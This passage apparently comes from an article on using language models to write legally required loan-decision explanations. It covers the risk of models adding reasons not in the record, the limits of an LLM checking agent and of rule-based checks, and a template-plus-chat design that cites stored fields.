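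A language model can write fluent explanations, but it can also add a reason that isn't in the record. Given two missed payments, it might write that the applicant's finances are "unstable", which sounds like a finding about her income. Huynh and colleagues avoided generative AI because a legally required explanation must be precise and must not mislead. XstrAI's checking agent reduces this risk, but it is also a language model, and the process ends after two revisions even if the agent still flags problems.

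Ordinary software has trouble checking such text. When Musicco and colleagues checked the explanations with fixed rules instead of a language model, the rules confirmed the direction of 98% of the factors in the clinicians' versions but only 38% in the patients' versions, which were worded more freely. A lender could keep the figures, reasons and deadlines in fixed sentences filled in from the record. A language model could then answer the applicant's follow-up questions, citing the stored field behind each answer.
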